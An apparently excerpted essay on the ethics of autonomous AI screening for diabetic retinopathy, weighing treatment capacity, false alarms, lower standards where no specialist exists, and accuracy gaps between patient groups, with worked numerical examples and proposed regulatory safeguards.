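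Suppose an AI correctly identifies 100 people who need treatment in each of two regions. In the first region 80 of them get it, and in the second only 30 do. If treatment saves the sight of half the people who receive it, it saves the sight of 40 people in the first region and 15 in the second. Better software could do little to close that gap. At a sensitivity of 87%, the 100 detected cases in each region come from about 115 people with the disease. A perfect AI would find all 115, but if the second region still treated only 30% of them, treatment would save the sight of just two or three more people there.

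False alarms make a shortage of appointments worse. Wolf and colleagues' trial had about 15 false alarms for every 10 true positives, though the ratio should be lower among adults, who have retinopathy more often. At that ratio, there are 150 false alarms for every 100 true cases, and all 250 people need an appointment. If a clinic sees them in no particular order and treats everyone who needs it, it can treat 80 of the true cases with 200 appointments, but only 30 with 75 appointments.

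The clinic with 75 appointments could do better by having a person check the 250 positive photographs first. Suppose the reviewer removes 120 of the false alarms and, by mistake, five true cases. That leaves 125 people for the 75 appointments, and about 57 of those seen will have the disease. A few hours of human review would nearly double the number treated, without anyone checking the photographs the AI had cleared.

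Detection has some value even without treatment. Patients who know they have retinopathy can try harder to control their blood sugar, which slows the disease, and a count of untreated patients is useful evidence in campaigns for more eye clinics. But a diagnosis can also bring fear and expense with no prospect of help. Sullivan would therefore require trial sites to document how many referrals they can handle before they enrol anyone, and trial budgets to state who will pay for further tests and treatment.

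### A lower standard where there is no care

According to KFF's *The Business of Health with Chip Kahn*, Wachter's position is that AI does not need to be perfect. This is most persuasive where patients would otherwise have no service, because an AI that is less accurate than a specialist can still do more good than nothing. Allowing it is also fairer, since the people who benefit are among the worst off. Patients still need to know that an all-clear can be wrong and that they should seek help if their sight changes.

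However, it matters why there is no specialist. A similar dispute arose in 1997 over trials in poorer countries that tested whether a short, cheap course of the drug zidovudine would stop pregnant women from passing HIV to their babies. Some women received a placebo, although doctors already knew that a longer course worked. Defenders of the trials pointed out that these women would otherwise have had no treatment, and critics replied that the sponsors could have paid for it. Likewise, a government that closes an eye clinic cannot fairly use the lack of a specialist to justify an inferior replacement. A charity has a much better case for bringing AI to a district that never had a clinic.

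Even a justified lower standard can become permanent. Once everybody has had a test, official figures show full coverage, and the pressure to train specialists fades. Sullivan proposes that trials set their obligations in advance, and a similar approach could prevent this. Before the service starts, a regulator could record how much less accurate it is than specialist care, name the body responsible for closing the gap and set a deadline. That body could hire staff, pay for remote readers or improve the AI until it is as good as specialist care.

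The penalty for a missed deadline should not fall on patients, as it would if permission for the AI simply expired and the district again had no test. A better penalty would require the funder to pay for remote readers from that date. Some of the money could come from the AI's savings, which several experts in the Delphi study wanted to spend on access to treatment.

### Averages and unequal errors

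*Novel artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema*, a review, warns that retinal AI may work less well outside the populations and settings its training data came from. Overall sensitivity can hide this difference. Suppose 900 of 1,000 people with retinopathy belong to a majority group and 100 to a minority, and the AI detects 90% of cases in the majority but only 60% in the minority. It finds 870 cases, so its overall sensitivity is 87%, about the same as in the pivotal trial. But 40 of the 130 missed cases are in the minority group, which has only a tenth of all cases.

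An update could make this worse while appearing to improve the AI. If the update raised sensitivity to 93% in the majority and cut it to 45% in the minority, the AI would find 882 cases in total instead of 870.

An AI that is less accurate for a minority can still leave them better off than having no AI. Suppose only 22% of them would otherwise see an eye doctor, who would detect 90% of cases. Without the AI, about 20 of their 100 cases would be found, compared with 60 using the original AI. Withdrawing it for the sake of equality would harm the people with the strongest complaint about its accuracy. They can still fairly object if the developer could have found more of their cases by training the AI on more photographs of people like them.

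Regulators need separate results for each group, which requires many patients. Measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points takes around 140 people with the disease. If one person in 20 has it, researchers must screen about 2,800 people in each group. Only 26 Black participants had the AI exam in Wolf and colleagues' trial, so its equal screening rates are no evidence of equal accuracy. Nichol and colleagues cite a model for another kind of imaging, chest X-rays, that underdiagnosed Black, Hispanic and Medicaid patients.

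Sullivan wants each trial to state in advance what difference between groups would trigger a response, and whether that response would be to modify the AI, restrict its use, monitor it more closely or not deploy it. Otherwise, a company that sees good average results first has an incentive to call any gap small. A retinal programme could decide in advance, for example, that if sensitivity in any group is more than five points below the average, a human will read that group's clear photographs until a new version passes the test. This would protect the minority better than excluding them from screening, because without screening only the 20 cases that eye doctors find would be detected.

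The rule also has to cover groups with too few cases to measure. If the programme assumed there was no accuracy gap for these groups, companies would benefit from recruiting few minority patients. The programme could instead keep human readers for these groups until it had enough results, provided readers were available. It should also set a minimum accuracy for every group, so that a company could not close the gap by making the AI worse for everyone else.

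Fairness is a reason to allow autonomous retinal screening for people who would otherwise go untested, as long as the service can treat the disease it finds and checks its accuracy in each patient group. It is also a reason to let AI renew prescriptions without prior review for people who struggle to see a doctor, but only if patients the AI turns away can afford to see the doctor it refers them to. Hospitals short of intensive-care staff might gain the most from automated dosing in septic shock, but they are also the least able to step in when it fails, so their patients should not be the first to depend on an unproven system.
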